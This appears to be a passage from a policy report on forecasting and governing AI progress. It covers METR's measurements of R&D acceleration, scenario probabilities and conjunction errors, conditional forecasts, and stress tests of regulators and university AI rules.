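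OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token. The company reports log-perplexity, also called loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct token)

The sum covers all N tokens in a test text, and a lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, so it gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%. That probability rose to about 40% for GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, and to about 47% for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, with a loss of about 0.76. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in ability, but nobody knows in advance which ability will appear at which loss.

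From these figures, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean that OpenAI is accelerating more than three times as much as Anthropic, because loss ignores the later stages of training, including the step-by-step reasoning that brought much of the progress before 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Any recovery from such a slow period produces a large ratio. He also mentions concerns that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, or another measurement artefact, affected the shape of the curve.

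The cause may also differ from company to company. OpenAI attributes its acceleration in pretraining mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Progress in its models' overall capabilities has accelerated less than progress in reducing their loss, if at all. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. These figures come from the Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

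METR's twofold figure also depends on the starting period, because growth in Anthropic's scores from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The choice of tests affects it as well. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Research also involves choosing which problem to work on, and these indices hardly measure that.

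METR has tried to measure research output more directly by comparing what people and AI models had to spend to make the same improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. It used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. Six models then tried to improve an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 for each attempt. The best models were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300, and some made no real progress. The comparison includes the cost of failed ideas, which a count of completed tasks omits, but it covers only one contest and models older than GPT-6 Astra.

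Together, the measurements are evidence that work computers can check has accelerated at Anthropic. They don't show that every leading company has accelerated by the same amount, or that work requiring scientific judgement has accelerated too.

### Who holds the data

The best evidence on R&D automation is productivity records, code histories and the results of unreleased models, and AI companies own nearly all of it. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

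Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the details, but a weaker reason for withholding them from a regulator that can keep them secret.

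Whether a twofold speed-up fades, persists or grows depends on bottlenecks such as computing power, data and the supply of new ideas. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the subject changed several times during the assessment. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore read that Anthropic has accelerated, but they cannot judge whether the next step looks more like Slow Burn or Take-Off.

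Outsiders also see the signpost late. When METR's report came out, Anthropic had not released three models it had finished training between July and October. Leaving out the newest internal models lowered the estimated speed-up from 1.9 to 1.7. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with no lasting change in pace. The internal data weakened that argument before any customer had used the new models.

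Companies' summaries cannot replace the underlying data. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal information, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. Incentives can distort such reports in either direction, since a company selling shares may want to advertise its AI's capabilities, while one facing new rules may prefer to play them down.

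Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. METR accepts no payment from them, but they give it free access to their models. OpenAI required its own communications and legal staff to approve METR's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record the same indicators in a standard format and share them with regulators or through a trusted consortium. No company has much reason to go first, because rivals might learn from its data and officials might act on it. OpenAI now says governments should require AI companies to report such indicators publicly, which would remove part of that problem.

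The invented regulator could start by asking each developer to report confidentially, every quarter, how its best internal model and its best public model score on one fixed index. The gap between the two would show how much warning the regulator would lose by relying on public scores alone.

### Signposts of adoption, jobs and governance

AI capability changes before the economy and institutions do. A government that wants to know how its economy or institutions are coping needs to measure them too, and most of those measurements become available later than measurements of capability.

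Revenue is one of the faster signs of adoption, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the early part of 2026. The apparent acceleration may only reflect a change in each company's share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so even if each keeps its own pace, the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, the total grows about fourfold when Anthropic has 10% of revenue and about eightfold when it has 70%.

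Spending within a company shows adoption in more detail. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. But researchers at an AI company get the newest tools first and know how to use them, so their usage is at best an early sign of how other workers will use AI.

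Productivity is harder to measure. METR's 2025 experiment found that AI tools made experienced software developers about 20% slower. A second experiment began that August with more developers and newer tools, but METR concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that its data gave an unreliable signal. Such experiments need people willing to do some of their work without AI, and those people become harder to find as the tools spread, which can make this signpost less reliable.

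Effects on jobs and wages appear later still, because employers have to reorganise before they change how many people they need. Sarma and colleagues think that labour policy can respond to observed displacement, but only if governments build unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits before the signpost appears, since these take years of legislation and administration. If AI automated many office jobs at once, the employment figures would show the problem too late for governments to prepare.

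Governance usually moves more slowly than any of these. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. Over the same period, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would grow about fiftyfold, and one that doubles every 3.6 months would grow more than two-thousandfold, though neither trend can be assumed to last that long.

Useful signposts of governance therefore show whether an institution can act, not only whether it has made an announcement. A company can easily promise to let outside evaluators in. The date when they first see an unreleased model is harder to fake, as are the number of inspectors a regulator has hired and the number of weeks an inspection takes. The invented regulator could publish the last two figures itself, without access to any company's secrets.

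## Adding probabilities to scenarios

To calculate how much they could learn from a signpost, the invented regulator's staff first gave each of their four scenarios a 25% chance. Many scenario planners would have refused, because they think probabilities defeat the purpose of a scenario. Forecasters think a scenario without probabilities can mislead the people who use it.

### The dispute over numbers

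The Government Office for Science deliberately doesn't estimate how likely its 2026 scenarios are. It wants to stretch policymakers' thinking, and a department that saw "5%" next to the Take-Off scenario might not read it. The office also argues that, unlike risk, deep uncertainty doesn't go away when people collect more data or calculate probabilities.

Adding probabilities also poses technical problems. The office's five scenarios are not mutually exclusive, because it expects the real future to contain elements of each and perhaps to move from one to another. Their percentages need not add up to 100, so it would be unclear what a 20% chance of Slow Burn meant. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) adds that the price of electricity, for example, is very unlikely to follow any scenario exactly, which makes a probability for that exact path close to meaningless. Publishing a scenario can also change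 how likely it is. For example, the national governments that set up the IPCC, the international climate panel, may respond to its scenarios by cutting emissions.

Forecasters reply that people who use scenarios weigh them anyway. If the regulator spends £8 million preparing for cheap models and £2 million preparing for expensive ones, the director has made a judgement about the two futures. But outsiders can't tell whether she thinks the first is four times as likely, or equally likely and four times as harmful. Because she never wrote her weights down, nobody can challenge them or check later whether they were any good.

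The British office also makes such judgements. It writes that AI systems will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that it expects rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". Readers could easily take "in most futures" for a probability, but it refers to most of the office's scenarios, and the office decided how many of each kind to write.

Another worry is false precision. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from a large tournament on world politics. Rounding the forecasters' percentages to a few broad categories made them less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information.

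Those were mostly short-term questions, but scenarios look further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders. Expertise therefore helps with some long-range questions, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. Rare disasters are harder still to forecast. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, co-written by George Wright, finds fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method for such events and finds scenario planning problematic too.

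The technical objections mostly disappear if the probabilities apply to defined outcomes instead of whole scenarios. A forecaster can give odds on more than fifty models arriving in 2030 without deciding where one scenario ends and the next begins. The staff can write the scenarios first and add the odds afterwards, so that the numbers don't limit what anyone imagines.

### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

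Each detail makes a scenario easier to picture and less likely to happen. Suppose that a scenario contains five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A scenario can be unlikely even when each of its details is likely. If it has five independent details, each with an 80% chance, the whole scenario has a 33% chance. With ten such details, the chance falls to 11%. The chance is higher if the details support one another. For example, if the first of five details has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the scenario has a 65% chance. However, a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely detail.

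People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, they may consider a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with China from any cause.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect such judgements and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which scored political experts' predictions over almost 20 years. The book divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ideas and are more willing to change their minds. Foxes generally forecast better.

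In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins describes the scenario exercise Tetlock ran around the time of Quebec's independence referendum. Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. He then split the question into more detailed paths that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked how likely each was. The total rose to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

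Scaling inflated probabilities down to total 100% doesn't correct them. Suppose an expert starts with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't. She then imagines six ways for it to break up and gives each 15%, for a total of 90%. Adding the original 70% makes 160%. When she scales everything down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 56%, almost double her original estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

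After Tetlock's experts made this kind of adjustment, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'. The economist Bryan Caplan noted on Econlib (2006) that a second exercise, on Japan's economy, also led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte, in a review of *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the increases were larger for specialists, for scenarios of change and for more detailed scenarios. All three are typical of AI exercises, in which experts write detailed accounts of upheaval.

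The evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they inflate probabilities. The evidence on accuracy comes from only two topics, and in both the dramatic change didn't happen. Quebec's 1995 referendum failed by about one percentage point, and if it had passed, some of the inflated estimates would have looked accurate. But estimates that total 158% are wrong whatever the outcome, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

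Scenarios also influenced forecasts in other experiments. In one study of demand for mobile phones, people who read an optimistic scenario made larger adjustments to a statistical model's forecasts, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). Adding an opposite scenario can cancel out the first one's influence or push people further towards the first. The review concludes that scenarios improve accuracy only in some circumstances, and that researchers don't yet know which.

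### Europe 2031 as a chain of assumptions

Kaltheuner's critique of the scenario Europe 2031 applies the same reasoning to a policy proposal. Kaltheuner objects that the story depends on a chain of assumptions that all have to hold. They include:

- AI will rival the industrial revolution, but within years instead of decades.
- The most advanced models will create unprecedented economic value.
- Nobody will find a cheap way to build such models.
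- Europe's own models are too far behind to rely on.
- Washington and Beijing will ban models that anyone can download.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 80% chance of being true, the full scenario would have a 33% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, and the assumptions are not independent. For instance, Europe is more likely to stay behind if there is no cheap way to build advanced models. The ban looks like the least likely assumption. A reader who gives it a 20% chance cannot give the full scenario more than 20%, however plausible the other assumptions are.

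The proposal that follows from the story would place 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in Europe by 2031. Kaltheuner calculates that Europe's capacity would have to grow from about 2 gigawatts to 55, which would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than Germany consumed in 2024. Much of that capacity would run American companies' models.

A scenario's low probability doesn't settle whether to build the data centres. Europe 2031 could argue that economic ruin is far worse than a surplus of data centres. That argument would then have to account for the drawbacks Kaltheuner lists, including the electricity use and the dependence on American cloud companies.

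It is also unfair to multiply the probabilities of the assumptions in only one scenario. A future in which AI progresses slowly and Europe catches up also depends on a chain of events, and its probability might be less than 33%. The same objection applies to dismissing AI 2027, another single-path scenario, because so many things in it have to go right. The number of assumptions a policy depends on matters more for a government. Training more engineers could be worthwhile even if only the first two assumptions hold, which has a probability of 64% if each is 80% likely. Buying guaranteed access to American models is worthwhile only if most of the assumptions hold.

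### From scenarios to questions that resolve

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) proposes a way to combine scenarios with forecasts. Planners first write scenarios, then look for short-term questions whose answers would favour one scenario over another. Each question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each answer, and planners watch whether the estimates move towards one scenario.

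Scoblic and Tetlock's example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Questions whose answers could point to a triumphant China included whether it would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020 and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer would show which scenario was unfolding, so they wanted a varied cluster of questions for each.

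This method can give a warning before a signpost appears. The regulator's staff originally put a 45% chance on their signpost, a free model that quickly matches the best closed one. If it appeared, the scenario with cheap, freely available models would rise to 44%, and if not, it would fall to 9%. Suppose that forecasters now raise the chance of the signpost to 70%. The scenario's probability becomes:

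0.7 × 44% + 0.3 × 9% ≈ 34%

This is just above one in three, the probability at which the director should start preparing if neglect is twice as bad as a false alarm. She can therefore act on the forecast before the signpost appears, provided the forecasters are trustworthy.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version in a project called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) built four scenarios from two variables, the tensions between the United States and China and the fortunes of the American AI industry. They dropped the scenario with falling tensions and a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely. They broke the other three into near-term predictors, chose metrics for each predictor, and asked a crowd to forecast the metrics. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate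 students.

To compare metrics as different as visas and military contracts, the team measured how far the crowd expected each one to leave its historical path:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

The projection from past data for American trade with China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd forecast $510 billion, a departure of −0.8. The actual figure was $560 billion, a departure of −0.5.

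The table shows the team's first reading. A dash means that the predictor has no bearing on that scenario.

| Predictor | Expected departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China tensions | +0.6 | For | Against | For |
| Pentagon spending on AI research | +0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Commercial spending on AI research | +0.2 | Against | For | For |
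| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | – |
| Remote technology work | +5.2 | Against | For | – |

Page and colleagues concluded that the first and third scenarios were the leading ones, both of which involve rising tensions and more military spending on AI. But this depends on counting the predictors instead of adding up their sizes. If you add them, Virtually Integrated scores highest by far at +4.3, compared with +1.0 for the Tense scenario and −4.3 for Domestic & Securitized, because of the very large increase in remote work. The team didn't combine the predictors into one number per scenario because, they argued, this would magnify errors when there were so few predictors. That was sensible, although it left the most important step to judgement.

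The crowd did fairly well on the individual metrics. After 16 had resolved, CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results* reported a mean error of 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.55 for the projections from past data. The crowd was more accurate on eight metrics, the projections were more accurate on three, and they practically tied on five. CSET warned that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen data from part of the period they were forecasting.

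In one of its failures, the crowd expected the Pentagon's AI contracts and grants to rise well above trend, but both came in below it. Reversing only that row of the table gives Virtually Integrated three predictors for and two against, and Domestic & Securitized two for and three against. The crowd could therefore beat the projections on average and still point to the wrong scenario. CSET's results cover only the metrics, so they can't show how often this happens.

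Foretell became part of a larger forecasting programme for the US government in January 2022, according to CSET. RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since developed a more elaborate version. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026), Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman choose questions by how valuable the answers would be, and use the forecasts to update the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts a key assumption, the planners revise the scenario as well as its probability.

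### What experts expect

A simpler way to weigh scenarios is to ask experts where on the matrix they expect the world to end up. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. It asked how widely the ability to develop frontier AI will have spread by 2035, and what form AI governance will take then.

On the first axis, 46% of the experts expected this ability to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose a position in between. Jessica Brandt and Adam Segal, who wrote up the results, think the two camps disagree about technology, with one expecting progress to keep requiring ever more computing power and the other expecting breakthroughs that make advanced models small and cheap.

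The experts agreed much more on the second axis. More than 80% expected fragmented governance, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep up with AI. More than 70% named a serious accident as the most likely trigger for change. The experts thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules. Three quarters expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states.

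At least 34% of the experts must therefore expect wide diffusion with fragmented governance, and at least 26% concentration with fragmented governance. Less than 20% fall in the other two quadrants combined, so governance would make a poor axis for this group, which would learn more by assuming fragmentation in all four scenarios.

These percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. Suppose 80% of a group expect fragmentation. If those experts each give it a 60% chance and the rest each give it 40%, the group's average probability is 56%. If they instead give it 95% and the rest give it 5%, the average is 77%. A government would want to know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

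The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked how likely each one was. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and greatly shortens research that now takes years. On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% probability and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

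These figures are harder to interpret than they look. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what share of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. One person might answer 23% for rapid progress because she is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it, in which case she is sure it will not win the vote. Another might give the same answer because she thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it.

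Because panellists choose the "best match", the slowest and fastest scenarios also have to cover more extreme outcomes. If AI progress stopped completely, panellists would have to choose the slow scenario, though the critique describes even that one as extremely aggressive. One of the people behind LEAP agreed that the categories work this way and said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also agreed to make clear that its figures refer to the best-matching scenario. Planners can use the figures as a rough guide to expert opinion, but not as the probability that AI progress will stall or take off.

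The panel's experts also disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. A government that consulted a single expert would therefore miss about half of it.

Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) introduced a wave of questions, including one about when the rapid scenario would arrive. A date is more useful to a legislature because it can be compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

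### Conditional forecasts

A probability can help officials judge how worried to be, but it doesn't show them what to do. Sarma and colleagues observe that if a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, decision-makers still don't know whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if a certain condition holds. The conditional trees in the extinction study used earlier events as conditions, but for decisions the most useful condition is usually a policy.

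Suppose the regulator wants to avoid a backlog in 2030, and parliament is considering a law that would let inspectors check a sample of models. The staff reduce their scenarios to two and make these invented estimates:

| Scenario | Chance of scenario | Chance that parliament passes the law | Chance of backlog with the law | Chance of backlog without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models arrive | 50% | 80% | 60% | 90% |
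| Few models arrive | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

Overall, there is a 38% chance of a backlog. Unlike that number, the last two columns are useful for deciding whether to support the law, because they show that it reduces the risk in both scenarios and helps most when many models arrive.

The wording of the staff's question can make the law appear to cause backlogs. If they simply ask how likely a backlog is if parliament passes the law, the correct answer is 54%, compared with 25% if parliament doesn't pass it. The difference arises only because parliament is much more likely to pass the law when many models are arriving. The experts in the CFR survey expect something similar for AI governance in general. If a serious accident leads to strict rules, forecasters will associate strict rules with a more dangerous world.

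To find the effect of the law itself, the staff should keep the chances of the two scenarios fixed:

P(backlog if parliament is made to pass the law) = Σ P(scenario) × P(backlog | scenario, law)

This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 33%. The same calculation without the law gives 50%, so the law lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points. Scenarios help here because they separate the outside conditions from the policy. They also remove one objection to probabilities. The British scenarios assume no intervention by the UK government, so forecasters could estimate outcomes on that assumption and then again with a proposed policy.

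Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tried combining scenarios with forecasts on AI risk and policy in a workshop called AI Pathways. They wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and gathered about 20 forecasters and subject experts. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, meaning that new information could easily change them.

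Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If parliament passes the law, nobody will observe a 2030 without it, so half of the forecast stays untested. The regulator can still score the other half, and over many decisions it would learn whose conditional forecasts to trust. Until it has that record, the estimates are most useful for finding where its staff disagree. For example, two inspectors might both expect a backlog, but one might think sampling would prevent it while the other thinks developers would respond by submitting more models.

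## Testing whether governance institutions can adapt

The invented regulator's director might learn from a forecast that a backlog is likely, but not whether her office could deal with one in time. A stress test can help her find out. People have tried such tests on AI rules with documents, role-play and expert ratings, and they have mostly found that somebody is in charge on paper but has no workable procedure or has too little time.

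### The steps of a stress test

The tester first states the institution's task precisely enough that failure would be obvious. "Inspect every advanced model before it goes on sale" meets this standard, whereas "Keep AI safe" is so vague that officials could argue about almost any outcome. The tester then places the institution in each scenario, leaves its rules unchanged and looks for the breakpoint, the first level of change at which a rule or institution stops working as intended. If the institution can inspect only ten models a year, the inspection rule's breakpoint is the eleventh.

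For each failure, the tester asks who would notice, who could act and how long the response would take. The regulator's staff might fill in this table, in which every entry is invented.

| Scenario | Where the rule fails | Who would notice | Who could act | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to build, given away | 300 models arrive in a year | Inspectors, from the queue | Parliament, by allowing samples | 30 months |
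| Expensive to build, given away | Users alter models that have already passed | Nobody has this job | Parliament, by making someone track altered copies | Unknown |
| Cheap to build, kept in-house | 40 models arrive in a year | Inspectors, from the queue | Finance ministry, by paying for more inspectors | 15 months |
| Expensive to build, kept in-house | It works | – | – | – |

In the first and third scenarios, the inspectors would notice the problem because the queue would be growing. The failure in the second would be much harder to spot, because the files would show that every model had passed. Parliament's ability to legislate quickly makes little difference if nobody has the job of noticing a failure.

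### Response time and lead time

An institution can adapt to a development in time if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to implement ≤ lead time

Lead time starts when someone first observes the signpost. Time to detect is how long officials then take to accept that it is real. In the first scenario, the staff might need three months to confirm the signpost, parliament 18 months to change the law, and the inspectors nine months to write a sampling procedure and learn to use it, for a total of 30 months. If the 300 models arrive 18 months after the signpost first appears, the regulator will be a year late.

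The inspectors could prepare while parliament is still debating, which would cut the total to 21 months, but that is still three months too long. The obvious place to save time is parliament's 18 months. If the law already let the director switch to sampling, and she took a month to decide, the total would fall to 13 months even without that overlap.

The same comparison is possible with real measurements of AI progress. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures for the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes about half the time. For software tasks, it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026:

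12 hours / 4 minutes = 180 ≈ 2^7.5

Seven and a half doublings in 23 months is about one every three months. A rule-making process that takes two years would span about eight doublings. If the trend held, by the end AI systems could handle tasks more than 200 times as long as those they could handle at the start.

There are good reasons not to rely on that figure. The Government Office for Science warns that success on these tasks doesn't imply the same autonomy in other work. The calculation also uses only two points, and the wide interval around the second gives anything from six and a half to ten doublings in two years. METR's longer trend, a doubling every seven months since 2019, gives fewer than three and a half over the same period. Starting from 12 hours, AI would reach tasks of about three working weeks on the slower trend and well over a working year on the faster one.

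The number of doublings also doesn't show whether a particular rule will fail. That depends on the rule's breakpoint:

months until the breakpoint = doubling time × log₂(breakpoint / current level)

Suppose a country lets companies run AI agents unsupervised because it assumes that no agent can complete a task that takes a person a month, or about 160 hours. Starting from a task horizon of 12 hours, that assumption would fail after 3.7 doublings, which would take just under a year if the horizon doubles every three months and 26 months if it doubles every seven. A two-year legislative process would finish about a year late in the first case and two months early in the second, so whether ordinary legislation looks fast enough depends on which trend the government chooses.

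The EU's AI Act shows how long a response can take. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. Its rules for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

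It may be fairer to start counting from November 2022, when ChatGPT's release made general-purpose models an urgent issue. From then, enforcement took 44 months, even though the EU already had a bill in progress. The whole rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours happened between the Parliament's vote and the first date on which the Commission could impose a fine. Even so, the Act's duties to document a model and assess its risks still work when the model improves, and the Commission can update some technical thresholds without a new law. But a government that starts from nothing after a signpost appears should not expect to move faster than the EU did.

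### How British officials use the scenarios

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises for departments that use its 2026 scenarios. In one, backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to find the actions that would lead to it. They separate what the UK controls from what it can only influence. In another, a stress test, they ask what would help or hinder a policy in each of the five scenarios, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or adapt now.

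The third exercise adds a shock. The office describes three types. A policy that officials expect to work might fail, for example because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose AI system for every possible use. A trend might stop, for instance if one company gained a lead that the other big technology companies couldn't close. Or something might happen that hardly anyone expects, such as universal support for common safety standards.

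Backcasting is useful for planning, but officials learn little from it about whether they could cope with a future they did not choose. Stress tests and shocks are better for that. However, the office's questions for these exercises don't include how long a response would take. A department could follow the guidance and conclude that a policy needs to change in two of the scenarios, without finding out that it couldn't make the change in time.

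The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios to its own field. It stopped treating AI capability as uncertain and assumed it would be high. The department reasoned that advanced AI would exist anyway, and that the strategic question was how the British health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It also redefined several of the other uncertainties. For example, it expanded global cooperation to include whether the UK builds its own AI or buys it from abroad.

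The department then chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined each scenario's effects on the health and care systems, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. Clinicians, regulators, academics and others said in interviews whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them, and the department revised them accordingly.

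Holding AI capability fixed let the department concentrate on matters it can influence, but it excluded Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. A hospital that had stopped training radiologists because it expected much better AI would be in trouble in Slow Burn, and the department would be unlikely to discover this from the remaining scenarios. In Open Frontier, AI still displaces many workers, and security measures struggle to contain many harms. The published case study describes the department's procedure but doesn't identify any policy that failed.

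### Raising AI autonomy until university rules fail

The best example of a test with published results comes from *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026), which checked whether 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia could deal with 15 scenarios. Pairing each university with each scenario gave 75 cases. Poudyal fixed the documents, scenarios and scoring rules on 20 July 2026, before evaluating any case, and finished on 6 August.

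The scenarios cover five areas of university life, with three levels of AI autonomy in each. In augmentation, AI helps a person who stays in control. In delegation, it carries out a limited task and a person reviews the result. In autonomous substitution, it has standing authority or acts across several settings with little review. In one area, for example, AI helps a student follow a lecture under augmentation, attends in the student's place under delegation, and represents the student in an appeal under autonomous substitution.

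Poudyal scored each case from 0 to 3 on six points:

- whether the documents recognise the situation
- whether they name a decision-maker and give that person criteria and a process
- whether the rules are compatible with each other
- whether an affected person could follow the procedure
- whether there are safeguards for the relevant rights and risks
- whether the university can detect changes and revise its rules

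He judged each score separately instead of averaging them, because a good safeguard is of little use if nobody has the authority to apply it. A case counted as resolved if the documents prescribed an answer and scored 3 for recognition, authority, procedure and safeguards, and at least 2 for compatibility. It also counted as resolved, through "structured discretion", if the documents let a named person decide by stated criteria, with a usable procedure and a route for review or appeal. Other cases were indeterminate, unless the rules directly contradicted each other, which never happened. One serious gap, such as naming a decision-maker only in general terms, was enough to make a case indeterminate.

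| Level of autonomy | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Overall, 73% of cases were indeterminate, and the breakpoint varied by area. All five universities had a way to handle AI that remembered a student's work within one course, but none did once the AI combined data across courses. No university had a complete answer for any scenario in which AI attends for or represents a student.

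More autonomy did not always make a case harder to resolve. Only two of the five universities could fully deal with AI that helped a student draft an assignment, but four could deal with AI that produced the assignment. This is probably because existing misconduct rules cover work a student didn't write. A record of only the first breakpoint in each area would not show this pattern.

Every case had somebody nominally responsible. The most common problem, found in 50 cases, was that the documents gave that person too little guidance on criteria or procedure. Poudyal concludes that universities need, rather than another list of AI principles, to connect their existing roles to criteria, a procedure and a route for review.

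That conclusion depends heavily on one scoring rule. In 30 of those 50 cases, the vague authority was the only serious gap. Someone who thinks "ask your faculty" is good enough could count as many as 30 more cases as governed, which would cut the indeterminate share from 73% to 33%. The result for autonomous substitution would hardly change, because the average safeguard score across those 25 cases was 0.24. At least 19 of them therefore scored zero, which is a failure by itself. At the delegation level, however, at most one of the 21 indeterminate cases had a second serious gap. The finding that written rules no longer settle cases at full autonomy is therefore much more robust than the finding about delegation. Both findings still need to be checked by a second coder, since Poudyal scored every case alone.

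### What documents can show about behaviour

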